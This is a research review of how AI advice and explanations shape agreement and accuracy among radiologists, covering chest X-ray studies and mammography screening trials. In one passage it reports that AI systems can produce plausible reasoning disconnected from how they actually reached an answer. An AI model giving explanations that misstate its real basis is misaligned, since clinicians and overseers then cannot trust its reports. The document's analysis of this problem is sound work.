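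But specialists can benefit from explanations too. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024), 76 dermatologists were significantly more accurate with explained advice than with advice alone, and the gain barely correlated with their experience. The radiologists' results on the most difficult chest X-ray suggest that whether an explanation helps may depend more on how hard the image is for the reader than on the reader's job title or years of practice.

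The AI's error rate matters because the same explanation can help on one film and mislead on another. In the lung lesion experiment, heatmaps increased the share of correct answers by 9.7 points when the advice was right and reduced it by 6.9 points when the advice was wrong. With the AI wrong on 10% of films, the net gain was about eight points. If radiologists had behaved the same way with a less accurate AI, the gain would have been about five points at an error rate of 30% and zero at around 58%. This calculation treats every mistake as equally serious, although a missed cancer matters much more than an extra scan.

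The type of explanation also affects what readers can do with it. A mark on a possible bleed shows them where to look again. With a similar ultrasound image, they first have to work out how it is similar, which several of the clinicians found confusing. An explanation can also be wrong whether or not the diagnosis is correct. *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 85 clinicians, using text and heatmaps.

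## When explanations match expert consensus and still do not help

Radiologists might disagree less if an AI gave them the reasons most of their colleagues would give. A direct test would show those reasons to radiologists who had reached a different conclusion, then measure how many changed their minds and whether they were right to. No published study appears to have done this, including the neural-symbolic work on chest X-rays, so the evidence is indirect.

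### The closest substitutes

*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023) tested an AI whose explanations closely matched those of human experts. Clinicians were no more accurate with it than with an AI that gave no explanations, but they trusted it more and were more confident in their own diagnoses. Some may therefore have become more confident in wrong diagnoses. The later experiment with 76 dermatologists did find a gain in accuracy.

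Trainees can move towards an expert consensus. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues quote a study in which the median kappa between trainee doctors and a World Health Organization expert panel rose from 0.7 to 0.8 after the trainees used a support system. But trainees have more to learn from an expert panel than other experts do.

Some evidence also suggests that the content of the reasons matters to experts. The University of Waterloo's *Ambiguity-aware AI Assistants for Medical Data Analysis* describes a simulated AI that warned experts which cases were likely to divide them and gave arguments for the conflicting answers. Either experts had picked these arguments from the guidelines or the researchers had drawn them at random. The relevance of the arguments affected how accurately experts corrected the AI's labels. This result concerns accuracy, and experts could become more accurate without agreeing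 more.

The most detailed substitute study used reasons from colleagues rather than from an AI. In *Understanding Expert Disagreement in Medical Data Analysis through Structured Adjudication* (Schaekermann, Beaton and colleagues, 2019), 36 sleep technologists labeled overnight recordings from 12 patients, with three technologists per patient. They classified each 30-second stretch as wakefulness or one of four stages of sleep, and disagreed on 4,543 of the 10,349 stretches. The three technologists for each patient then took turns reviewing the disputed stretches. Each saw the others' votes and any reasons from earlier reviewers, and had to cite a rule for their own answer. The rules had the form "if sign A and sign B are present, classify as X", much like those that neural-symbolic methods produce.

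After all three had taken their turn, 37% of the disagreements remained. The best predictor of a lasting disagreement was experts citing different signs. When only some of them mentioned slow waves, which are typical of deep sleep, the odds that the disagreement would last were about 167 times as high, after adjustment for other factors. Mixed levels of experience multiplied the odds by only 1.8. However, part of the larger effect comes from the method. An expert who chooses deep sleep will usually cite a rule about slow waves, and one who chooses a lighter stage will usually cite another, so experts who disagree will tend to cite different signs whatever the cause of their disagreement.

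The experts settled the other 63%, which suggests that reading a colleague's reasons can help. But they also saw the votes, and the first reviewer had only the votes as a guide. The study had no group that saw only the votes, so it can't show how much the reasons contributed. It also had no later test to show which experts had been right.

### Correct explanations for wrong advice

Kayser and colleagues tested what happens when AI advice that radiologists reject comes with an explanation they approve of. Their 85 participants, mainly from the UK and Romania, were doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each looked at 80 films. Every film came with some information about the patient and a finding that an AI suggested, such as "pneumonia". The participants judged the finding to be definitely present, maybe present or not present.

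The AI was right on 70% of the films. Each clinician saw 20 films with the suggestion alone, 20 with a Grad-CAM heatmap, 20 with a written explanation and 20 with both. The researchers varied the order and told the clinicians that each set came from a different AI, although the same network made all the suggestions.

Three experienced radiologists decided by majority vote whether each suggestion was right. They also rated the correctness of each explanation from 1 to 7, and the researchers averaged their ratings. When the suggestion was wrong, the radiologists rated how well the explanation pointed to findings relevant to that suggestion. An explanation for a false diagnosis of pneumonia could therefore score well by pointing to a real white patch. The ratings roughly measure whether an explanation matches the consensus, but not whether it is faithful.

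Kayser and colleagues split the explanations into a better-rated and a worse-rated half, which gives four combinations:

| | Worse-rated explanation | Better-rated explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Advice right | Confusing: may put the reader off correct advice | Convincing: supports correct advice |
| Advice wrong | Revealing: may expose the mistake | Misleading: makes the mistake more believable |

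The researchers chose films to give a wide spread of ratings, but did not write a good and a bad explanation for the same film. Films with better explanations may therefore have differed in other ways. For the comparison without an explanation, they sorted films by the average rating of all the explanations, so the two sets of films were not necessarily the same.

No type of explanation significantly changed overall accuracy, because gains on some films cancelled out losses on others. The next table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with no explanation. "Matched" covers the convincing and revealing explanations, and "mismatched" covers the other two kinds.

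| Explanation | Matched | Mismatched |
|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | +1.8 | −4.9 (p < 0.05) |
| Text | −0.8 | No clear effect |
| Both | +6.3 (p < 0.005) | −3.9 (p = 0.06) |

The figures for matched heatmaps alone and matched text alone are calculated from their reported differences from the combination. Another passage in the paper gives the combination's gain as 4.3 points. If that figure is correct, matched heatmaps alone made almost no difference.

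Explanations therefore helped most when their quality matched the quality of the advice. Clinicians more easily believed a wrong suggestion when the heatmap highlighted a plausible area, but a heatmap over an implausible area could make them doubt it. When clinicians correctly rejected the AI's advice, they found a heatmap more useful if radiologists had given it a lower rating.

Text explanations generally made clinicians more willing to agree with the AI. They accepted 67.3% of suggestions that came with text alone, versus an average of 63.8% under the other conditions. When the advice was wrong, they were 6.2 points less accurate with text alone than with heatmaps, and 7.3 points less accurate than with both. They were 10.1% more likely to agree with wrong advice when it came with a better-rated text explanation than when it came with no explanation. But they also followed correct advice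 more readily when its text was poor, so text shows no clear effect in the mismatched column.

The clinicians still ranked text explanations first and heatmaps last, below having no explanation at all. They also guessed that the AI with heatmaps was 17% less accurate than the AI with text, though both were equally accurate.

If the clinicians had decided independently, the higher acceptance rate would have raised the probability that two of them gave the same answer from about 0.54 to 0.56. Some of that extra agreement would have been on wrong answers. This estimate uses the same formula as the one for the lung lesion experiment.

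Some effects were no longer significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons, but the benefit of matched explanations with both text and heatmaps remained. The experiment shows that an explanation can mislead even if radiologists consider it correct. It provides less evidence about disagreement between experts, because specialists did not take part and the researchers excluded films that one radiologist had marked "definitely present" and another "not present". Even without those films, kappa between pairs of the three radiologists was only 0.45 to 0.50.

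### Three radiologists against two

Suppose five radiologists read a film with a white patch low in the right lung, and three call it pneumonia. An AI trained on majority labels also calls it pneumonia. Its explanation lists the reasons the three would give: the patch is consolidation, it contains an air bronchogram, and the heart is a normal size, which makes oedema less likely.

The fourth radiologist had called the patch oedema because she thought the heart was enlarged. The explanation shows her where she differs from the majority, but she has already looked at the heart, so being told it is normal gives her no new evidence. Radiologists often disagree about such signs, as the CheXpert readers did about enlarged hearts and the 36 radiologists did about highlighted areas of lung scans.

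A measurement could help a radiologist more than a reason. Duggan and colleagues describe a chest X-ray on which two radiologists in a panel of three at first saw no enlargement of the heart. The third measured the width of the heart relative to the chest, and the measurement convinced the other two. An explanation based on the original majority's view would have supported the answer that the panel later abandoned.

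The fourth radiologist might also discount the explanation because she has already made up her mind. Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that, in Xu and colleagues' experiment with skin images, clinicians were more likely to defer to the AI when they saw its suggestion before forming their own judgement. A radiologist who disagrees with the majority has already formed hers. That she would resist a consensus explanation for this reason is a conjecture.

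Radiologists also differ in how much weight they give an AI's advice. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026), a study of radiologists using an AI that looks for blood clots in the lungs, found that women agreed more often than men when the AI reported a clot. Agreement rates alone don't show whether the radiologists who agreed less were ignoring good advice or catching false alarms.

The fifth radiologist accepts every sign in the explanation. He puts the probability of pneumonia at 55%, but he reports pneumonia only above 60%. The explanation repeats reasons he has already taken into account, so it should not change his estimate.

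Two experiments fit this account, though neither tested it. AuntMinnie's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts* reports that radiologists in Gaube and colleagues' experiment became more confident but not significantly more accurate when they received correct, annotated advice. In the skin experiment, primary care clinicians did best with the AI's prediction alone. In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe quotes Xu's interpretation that clinicians compare the explanation with their existing diagnosis and medical training. This comparison makes bad explanations easier to reject but also limits how much good ones can add.

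Sharing reasons may not bring thresholds together either. Duggan and colleagues' two panels each discussed their films, but the second still reported many more abnormalities than the first. It reported airspace opacity, oedema and nodules on 50 to 66 more films each. The panels seem to have ended up with different thresholds. Agreeing on when to report pneumonia would address the fifth radiologist's disagreement more directly than explaining the signs of pneumonia.

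He might still change his answer if he trusts the AI. Suppose it gives a probability of 75% and he moves 30% of the way towards it:

55 + 0.3 × (75 − 55) = 61

After the advice, one of the two radiologists who had not reported pneumonia now reports it, so four of the five agree. This raises the number of agreeing pairs from 4 to 6 out of 10. If the remaining radiologist also gave in, all 10 pairs would agree, even though none of the radiologists would have learned anything new about the patch.

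### What a narrow majority is worth

The two dissenters do have some reason to reconsider, but it comes from the votes more than the explanation. Suppose each of the five is right 80% of the time, their errors are independent, and pneumonia was as likely as not before anyone read the film. The probability of these particular votes is:

- 0.8³ × 0.2² ≈ 0.020 if the patient has pneumonia
- 0.2³ × 0.8² ≈ 0.005 if the patient does not

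The votes are four times as likely if the patient has pneumonia as if the patient doesn't, so the majority has an 80% chance of being right. That is no better than a single radiologist's opinion, because the two votes against pneumonia cancel out two of the votes for it.

A close vote also suggests that the film is difficult. Five readers who are each right 80% of the time would split three to two on about 26% of films. If they were each right only 60% of the time, they would split that way on about 58%. If this is one of the harder films, the majority's chance of being right could be nearer 60% than 80%. When individual readers are usually wrong, the majority is wrong even more often than one reader alone, as the earlier calculation for three readers showed.

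A majority label does not show whether the vote was unanimous or three to two, and neither does an explanation that gives only the majority's reasons. Elangovan and colleagues report that all five CheXpert readers judged atelectasis absent on 200 of 500 films and present on 32, so at least one reader dissented on the other 268.

An explanation that matches the consensus can hide doubts within the majority. In the CheXthought study, Sharma and colleagues found that readers expressed uncertainty in 78.1% of the readings that mentioned pneumonia, compared with 47.7% for pneumothorax. If three of five radiologists choose pneumonia, all three may be unsure. If the AI then combines their answers into a firm diagnosis with three supporting signs, the other two will see more certainty than any of the three felt.

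### Reasons the AI did not use

The explanation could also inaccurately describe how the AI reached its answer. Sharma and colleagues cite research showing that AI systems wrote plausible reasoning disconnected from their actual computations, and that leading models scored well on image benchmarks without seeing the images. Concept models can have a similar problem. For example, XpertXAI shows its highest-scoring concepts whether or not they determined the diagnosis.

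Suppose the AI in the five-reader case had relied on a marker that the hospital puts on films from its intensive care unit, but its explanation mentioned an air bronchogram. The fourth radiologist could still look for the air bronchogram, and if it were there it would be real evidence. She would be mistaken only if she also treated the AI's conclusion as a separate expert reading of the patch. The explanation would make that conclusion appear to be based on this patient's lung, when it was actually based on how common pneumonia is among intensive care patients.

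In one of Kayser and colleagues' examples, the AI wrongly suggested atelectasis, and its poor explanations helped clinicians notice the mistake. If the AI always gave reasons that radiologists approve of, clinicians would lose this warning. Whether that would change how much experts disagree is conjecture, because the experiment did not test specialists or vary how faithful the explanations were.

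### When a radiologist has missed something

Explanations that match the consensus are much more likely to help when a dissenter overlooked the finding. Suppose the fifth radiologist had reported a normal film because he missed the patch, which lay partly behind the heart. A mark on the patch would give him evidence he had not considered, and he could check it in a few seconds.

Duggan and colleagues' panels show how easily such disagreements can disappear. Whenever radiologists on the first panel disagreed about whether there was a fracture, they reported one after discussion. Typically, some readers had missed a broken rib but quickly accepted it when a colleague pointed it out. No CT scan confirmed the fractures, so the panel may have agreed on some that were not real.

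The fracture results also show a weakness of relying on the majority. If two of three radiologists miss a fracture, the majority label is "no fracture", and an explanation based on it would contradict the one reader who was right. Agreement between the two panels, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.64 for majority votes and 0.75 when a fracture was counted if any panel member had seen one. For findings that are easy to miss but easy to confirm, an AI should probably point out what even one careful reader noticed.

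Fuller explanations can help people who are still learning. In *Expert Discussions Improve Comprehension of Difficult Cases in Medical Image Assessment* (2020), ten non-specialist eye care professionals received feedback on their mistakes, and some also read specialists' discussions of the cases. Those who read the discussions understood the reasons for the correct diagnosis better. A radiologist who rarely sees a particular disease may also benefit, but the study did not test specialists who already knew the arguments and rejected them.

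### What a decisive experiment would compare

A decisive experiment would begin with expert radiologists reading films without AI, to find out who disagrees with the majority of a separate expert panel. The researchers would record whether each dissenter missed the finding, disputed a sign, or accepted the signs but used a different threshold. They would then randomly assign the dissenters to reread the films under one of five conditions, each adding one thing to the condition before it.

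| What the dissenter sees | What the addition tests |
|---|---|
| The film again | Baseline: how often rereading alone changes an answer |
| The AI's conclusion | The effect of advice |
| How many panel members chose each answer | The effect of knowing the majority |
| The majority's reasons | The effect of a consensus-matching explanation |
| The minority's reasons | The effect of hearing the other side |

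Another group could see the AI's conclusion, the votes and randomly chosen reasons, like the random arguments in the Waterloo experiment. If the random reasons changed as many minds as the majority's real reasons did, the content of the explanation would not be what persuaded people.

The experiment would have to establish the correct diagnosis from CT scans, laboratory tests or follow-up rather than a panel vote. It would also need enough films that the majority misread. Researchers could then report agreement and accuracy separately for right and wrong majorities, and for each cause of disagreement.

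A study testing whether the majority's reasons persuade dissenters would have to be fairly large. Suppose 30% of dissenters change their answer after seeing the conclusion and the votes, and 40% when they also see the majority's reasons. Researchers would need about 350 readings by dissenters under each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level. They would need more if the same radiologists read many films, since one person's answers are not independent. If the reasons moved dissenters towards wrong majorities as often as towards right ones, they would increase agreement without helping anyone judge which majority to trust.

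## Clinical trials and ways of combining readers with AI

Most real-world evidence on resolving disagreements between radiologists and AI comes from breast cancer screening. Many European programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram. In the UK, the second reader may or may not know the first reader's decision, according to Imperial College London's *New research conducted using Google AI can match or exceed radiologists*. If the two disagree, the decision on whether to recall the woman for further tests goes to other readers or a meeting. Programmes can add AI at several points in this process.

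| Arrangement | Steps | Where disagreement appears |
|---|---|---|
| AI before the reading | The radiologist sees the AI's output, reads the images and decides | Nowhere on record, because the radiologist gave no answer without the AI |
| AI after a first reading | The radiologist gives an answer, sees the AI's output, and keeps or changes the answer | Between the radiologist's first answer and the AI's |
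| AI as one of two readers | A radiologist and the AI read separately, and other radiologists decide if they differ | In the final review, called arbitration |
| AI sorting cases by risk | The AI scores each case, then one radiologist reads the low-risk cases and two read the high-risk ones | Between two radiologists, but only in high-risk cases |
| AI flagging doubtful cases | The AI picks out cases where its own answer is unreliable or where readers are likely to differ, and radiologists give these extra attention | In a prediction, before anyone has read the case |

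A result for one way of combining readers with AI is a poor guide to the others. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (2026), a systematic review, pooled three prospective trials and estimated that AI raised cancer detection by 13%, with a confidence interval from a 17% fall to a 55% rise. The review advises against using this figure because the trials addressed different questions.

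### Before or after the first reading

A US trial that began in October 2025 has a planned enrolment of 400,000 people, according to the registry entry in BiotechHunter's *A Trial Comparing Screening Mammography With and Without Assistance From Artificial Intelligence*. When radiologists open an examination in the AI group, they first see a one-page AI report that includes the overall risk. The trial can show whether such reports improve detection on average, but not which decisions they changed, because radiologists give no unaided answer for examinations in that group.

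The German screening programme has tried the opposite order in routine use. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) followed 461,818 women and 119 radiologists. The radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the AI. If a radiologist judged a mammogram clear but the software had rated it among the most suspicious, a "safety net" alert marked the suspicious region and prompted the radiologist to reconsider.

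The alert appeared for 2,233 of the 260,739 women in the AI group. Radiologists rejected 1,156 of these alerts (52%) and accepted 1,077. Accepted alerts, like any suspicious reading, went to a conference of at least the two readers and a head radiologist before any recall. About half of the accepted alerts (541) led to a recall, and 204 led to a cancer diagnosis.

Radiologists also overruled the AI when it tagged mammograms as normal. It gave this tag to 59% of mammograms in the AI group, and 8,032 of these still went to a conference because a reader found something suspicious. The conferences recalled 1,905 of the women, and 20 had cancer. That is about one cancer for every 400 overruled "normal" tags, compared with one for every five accepted alerts. The number of cancers among the rejected alerts would be just as useful, but finding them takes years of follow-up.

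After adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the AI and 5.7 without it, while recalls fell slightly. The share of cases that went to a conference for discussion barely changed, at 11.3% with the AI and 11.1% without. The radiologists chose when to use the AI, so this is weaker evidence than a randomised trial would give.

### Rechecking what a radiologist left unmarked

RADAR applies the safety-net idea to chest X-rays. Vutukuri, Awasthi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the First Read*, describe how it works:

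1. The radiologist draws a box around each abnormality.
2. A neural network draws its own boxes around anything that looks abnormal.
3. The program discards each of its boxes that overlaps one of the radiologist's.
4. It shows the remaining boxes, without a diagnosis, and the radiologist accepts or rejects each one.

This design allows for some differences between readers. RADAR suggests only regions that the radiologist left unmarked, so if a radiologist boxes a white patch and calls it oedema, RADAR won't flag it even if other radiologists would call it pneumonia. But it can't distinguish a finding that a radiologist overlooked from one they saw and dismissed, since neither has a box. A radiologist with a high threshold for reporting faint shadows could therefore get many unwelcome suggestions.

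Vutukuri and colleagues tested RADAR on simulated mistakes. They took X-rays that radiologists at two Vietnamese hospitals had marked with boxes, merged the overlapping boxes, and deleted one box at random from about 30% of the abnormal films. RADAR found 204 of the 263 deleted boxes, or 78%, but only 44% of its suggestions were correct, which implies about 260 false suggestions. Filtering out films the AI considered normal raised the share of correct suggestions to 48% but lowered the share of deleted boxes found to 69%.

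Real mistakes would probably be harder to catch than random deletions. Radiologists tend to miss findings that are faint or hidden behind other structures, whereas random deletion is as likely to remove an obvious finding. No radiologist used RADAR in the study, so it is also unknown how many correct suggestions radiologists would have accepted.

### AI as one of two readers

Replacing one of two radiologists with an AI halves the number of initial readings radiologists do, but creates more disagreements. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, tested this with old mammograms from 50,000 women at two London centres. They kept the first radiologist's original decision, replaced the second radiologist with Google's AI, and had 22 readers arbitrate in pairs. At the first centre, which arbitrated only when the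 two readings differed, disagreements rose from 3.9% of cases to 9.4%. The second centre arbitrated every case that either reader wanted to recall, and its arbitration rate rose from 11.3% to 13.8%.

After arbitration, the results with the AI were about as good as with two radiologists. Readings with the AI detected 49.2% of cancers, and those without it detected 48.0%. Both figures are low because Warren and colleagues count a cancer as missed even if it was found only years later. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom the readers correctly cleared, was 96.8% with the AI and 96.5% without it.

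The arbitrators overruled the AI in 2,307 of the 3,124 cases where it flagged a woman without cancer for recall. They also overruled it for 93 women who had cancer or later developed it, and 80 of these cancers were found only between screening rounds or at the next round. Before arbitration, either the radiologist or the AI had flagged 32% of the cancers that appeared between rounds. Only 9% were still flagged after arbitration, so this step removed most of the potential for earlier detection.

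Warren and colleagues suggest that better explanations could help, but their data put a limit on how much. Among the 84 overruled cancer cases with a known location, the AI had marked only the wrong place in 36. A faithful explanation of those marks would have given the arbitrators more reason to reject them. In the other 48, the AI had marked at least one cancer correctly, but 20 of these also had false marks elsewhere. Many of the women also had earlier mammograms, which the arbitrators could compare but the AI did not use.

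The Swedish study ScreenTrustCAD kept both radiologists and added AI as a third reader. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, the radiologists could not see the AI's results, and a high AI score sent a mammogram to a consensus discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged it. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports what happened after these discussions. The last column below is the product of the two reported percentages.

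| Who flagged the mammogram | Recalled after discussion | Recalled women who had cancer | Cancers found per 100 flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 14.2% | 3.4% | 0.5 |
| AI alone | 4.6% | 22% | 1.0 |
| Both radiologists | 57.2% | 2.5% | 1.4 |
| AI and one radiologist | 38.6% | 25% | 9.7 |
| AI and both radiologists | 82.6% | 34.2% | 28.2 |

The panels recalled women flagged by only one radiologist three times as often as those flagged only by the AI, yet the AI's flags led to the detection of twice as many cancers. This suggests that the panels were too sceptical of the AI or too trusting of a lone colleague, but they may instead have picked out the AI's few good flags and correctly rejected the rest. The investigators plan to check how many of the women the panels did not recall later developed cancer.

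Knowing that a mark came from an AI explains at most part of this scepticism. Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, had four radiologists check marks that either an AI or another radiologist had made on mammograms from 220 women. They agreed with 92.8% of the human readings and 80.3% of the AI's, partly because the AI gave more false alarms. They dismissed 13 correct AI marks on cancers, but no correct human ones. In six of the 13 cases, they didn't know the marks were from an AI. The cancers were mostly small or subtle, so the radiologists may have dismissed the marks more because they looked unconvincing than because of their known source.

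Knowing the source seemed to help the radiologists correct mistakes. They corrected 19.1% of the first reader's errors when they knew who or what had made them, compared with 13.6% when they did not.

### The Swedish trial

The strongest evidence for any of these arrangements comes from a randomised trial of about 106,000 women in Sweden. Half had the usual reading by two radiologists. For the other half, an AI gave each mammogram a score from 1 to 10, and the score determined what happened next:

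| AI score | Radiologists | Marks on the mammogram |
|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | One | None |
| 8–9 | One | Suspicious areas |
| 10 | Two | Suspicious areas |

Radiologists saw the score from the start. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) explains that the software hid the marks at first, and that radiologists were supposed to turn them on only at the end of their reading. The trial therefore combined sorting by risk with a score before the reading and marks at the end. Radiologists could refer any difficult case to two colleagues for a joint decision.

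*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the main results. Screening detected 80.5% of cancers in the group with AI and 73.8% in the group without it. The rest were interval cancers, which doctors diagnosed after a clear mammogram and before the next round or within two years. There were 1.55 of these per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, with 772 false alarms with AI and 765 without it. Radiologists made 44% fewer readings with AI.

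Even here, radiologists often overruled the AI. They were told to recall every woman in roughly the top 1% of risk unless the AI's finding was obviously false, but they recalled only 38.9% of these women, which helps explain why false alarms did not rise.

The AI group differed from the other group in the number of readers, the scores, the marks and the instructions, so the trial can't show how much each contributed. The marks showed where to look but not why an area was suspicious, and no group received the scores without the marks. The results therefore can't show whether explanations had an effect of their own.

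These results also can't show whether radiologists agreed more. Only about 7% of women in the AI group had a score high enough for two radiologists to read their mammograms, and the second reader could see the first one's assessment. Most of the other mammograms had a single reader, so there was no second opinion to compare. Readers referred a similar proportion of cases to colleagues in both groups (3.8% with the AI and 3.7% without), but they could refer a case without disagreeing about it.

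### Flagging doubtful cases

An AI could also warn radiologists when not to rely on it. In *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias in Screening Mammogram*, Hall (December 2026) reported on a system that Manisha Bahl of Massachusetts General Hospital and colleagues had presented at the annual meeting of the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA). The system sorts mammograms into three zones: reliable positive, reliable negative, and uncertain, where radiologists should use their own judgement.

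With this guidance, readers detected 95% of cancers (the article also gives 93%), compared with 73.3% with standard AI and 61.7% without AI. Specificity and overall accuracy were not significantly different from those of unaided reading. Only 66.4% of the mammograms that readers judged clear without AI were free of cancer, so the test set must have contained far more cancers than ordinary screening. Bahl calls for larger reader studies.

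The zones describe the AI's uncertainty, which may overlap with disagreement between radiologists. AuntMinnie's *Hybrid AI model shows success in breast cancer screening* describes a Dutch system that leaves cases to radiologists when the AI is unsure. The system reduced their workload by 38% without changing recall or detection rates. Sarah Verboom, who led the study, said radiologists also made more mistakes on the cases where the AI was unsure. The system therefore concentrates their work on the cases where a second human opinion is most useful. The CheXthought model's poor results for individual findings showed that predicting disagreement directly is harder.

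A hospital could give the AI a vote on cases that divide its radiologists. Bosbach, Senge and colleagues (2025) discussed mixed panels of humans and AI in *Diagnostic decision-making in hybrid Human-AI multirater disagreement settings*, presented at the 2025 RSNA meeting. In the simplest panel, two radiologists and an AI vote on a yes-or-no question. The AI's vote changes nothing when the radiologists agree and decides the result when they disagree. The panel's accuracy on divided cases therefore depends on the AI's accuracy on those cases, not its overall accuracy. If the AI is right on 90% of all cases but only 60% of those that divide the radiologists, the panel will be right on 60% of the divided cases.

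### When both readers see the same AI output

Shared AI advice can lead readers to make the same mistakes in double reading, as in the earlier example of a majority vote.

Suppose two radiologists each miss 25% of cancers without help, and an AI marks 90% of cancers. A radiologist who sees the AI's output misses 10% of the cancers it marks but 60% of those it doesn't, because the lack of a mark reassures them. The two radiologists' errors are otherwise independent.

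| Who sees the AI's output | Both miss the cancer | They disagree about a cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Neither radiologist | 6.3% | 37.5% |
| One radiologist | 3.8% | 32.5% |
| Both radiologists | 4.5% | 21.0% |

Each radiologist misses 15% of cancers with the AI and 25% without it. They disagree least when both see its output, but there are fewer cancers that both miss when only one sees it, because the other is not reassured by a missing mark. This advantage depends on how strong that reassurance is. If radiologists using the AI missed 40% of unmarked cancers instead of 60%, it would be better for both to see the output, with 2.5% of cancers missed by both instead of 3.3%.

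In the German programme, both radiologists used the AI for 107,769 women and only one did for 152,970, but the main analysis combined the two groups. Comparing them could show how much independent reading matters in practice, though researchers would have to account for the fact that radiologists chose when to use the AI.

The Swedish trial deliberately used AI risk scores to influence its readers. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, expected radiologists to raise fewer false alarms when they knew a case was low-risk and to miss fewer cancers when they knew it was high-risk. The low scores were usually right, as screening found only six cancers among the first 30,464 women with scores from 1 to 7. But one radiologist, instead of two, read each low-scoring case, so if the AI underrated a cancer, its detection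 depended on one person who had just seen a reassuring score. Lång and colleagues warn that radiologists could come to rely too much on the AI over time.

A cancer that AI fails to flag may be more dangerous than a false alarm. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* quotes researchers who advise companies to focus on reducing these misses, because readers may dismiss false alarms themselves. The researchers also found that reading times were longer when there were more marks.

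### Whether to show disagreement or reduce it

The main argument against exposing more disagreement is that resolving it takes time. Warren and colleagues assume that an arbitration takes five times as long as a single reading. With that assumption, their counts of readings and arbitrations give a time saving of about a third at each centre, although they report 36% and 44%. A companion study, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026), uses the same assumption and finds a saving of 32%, even though arbitration readings rose by 60%. Overall, then, the time saved exceeded the time added by extra arbitration. But arbitration may require more senior staff than first readings do, and a hospital short of senior staff could still face delays.

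Having no radiologist read the mammograms that AI tags as normal would reduce disagreement with less work. Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened if the German programme had automatically cleared all of these mammograms. The AI group would have had 19% fewer conferences and 15% fewer recalls than the group without AI, and would still have found 17% more cancers. However, that screening would have missed the 20 cancers that radiologists found by overruling the "normal" tag.

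Exposing a disagreement between a radiologist and an AI is useful only if the people who settle it can tell which is right. The 204 cancers in Germany began as such disagreements, and a system designed only to produce agreement could have hidden them. But in London, arbitrators rejected most of the extra early cancers that the AI had flagged, many of which may have been too faint for anyone to confirm.

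Radiologists also differ on whether to keep a record of their disagreements with AI. On *The Reading Room Podcast* (Hall, 2026), Bahl gives the example of an ultrasound AI that recommends a biopsy for a mass she knows has been stable for a year. Her department doesn't save the AI's output, partly because radiologists would have to justify each disagreement in their reports. Amy Patel's breast centre does save it, so that staff can audit the software. Wendie Berg of the University of Pittsburgh adds that a later version may give a different answer for the same image. A hospital that hasn't saved the original output can't later find out whether its radiologists were right to overrule it.
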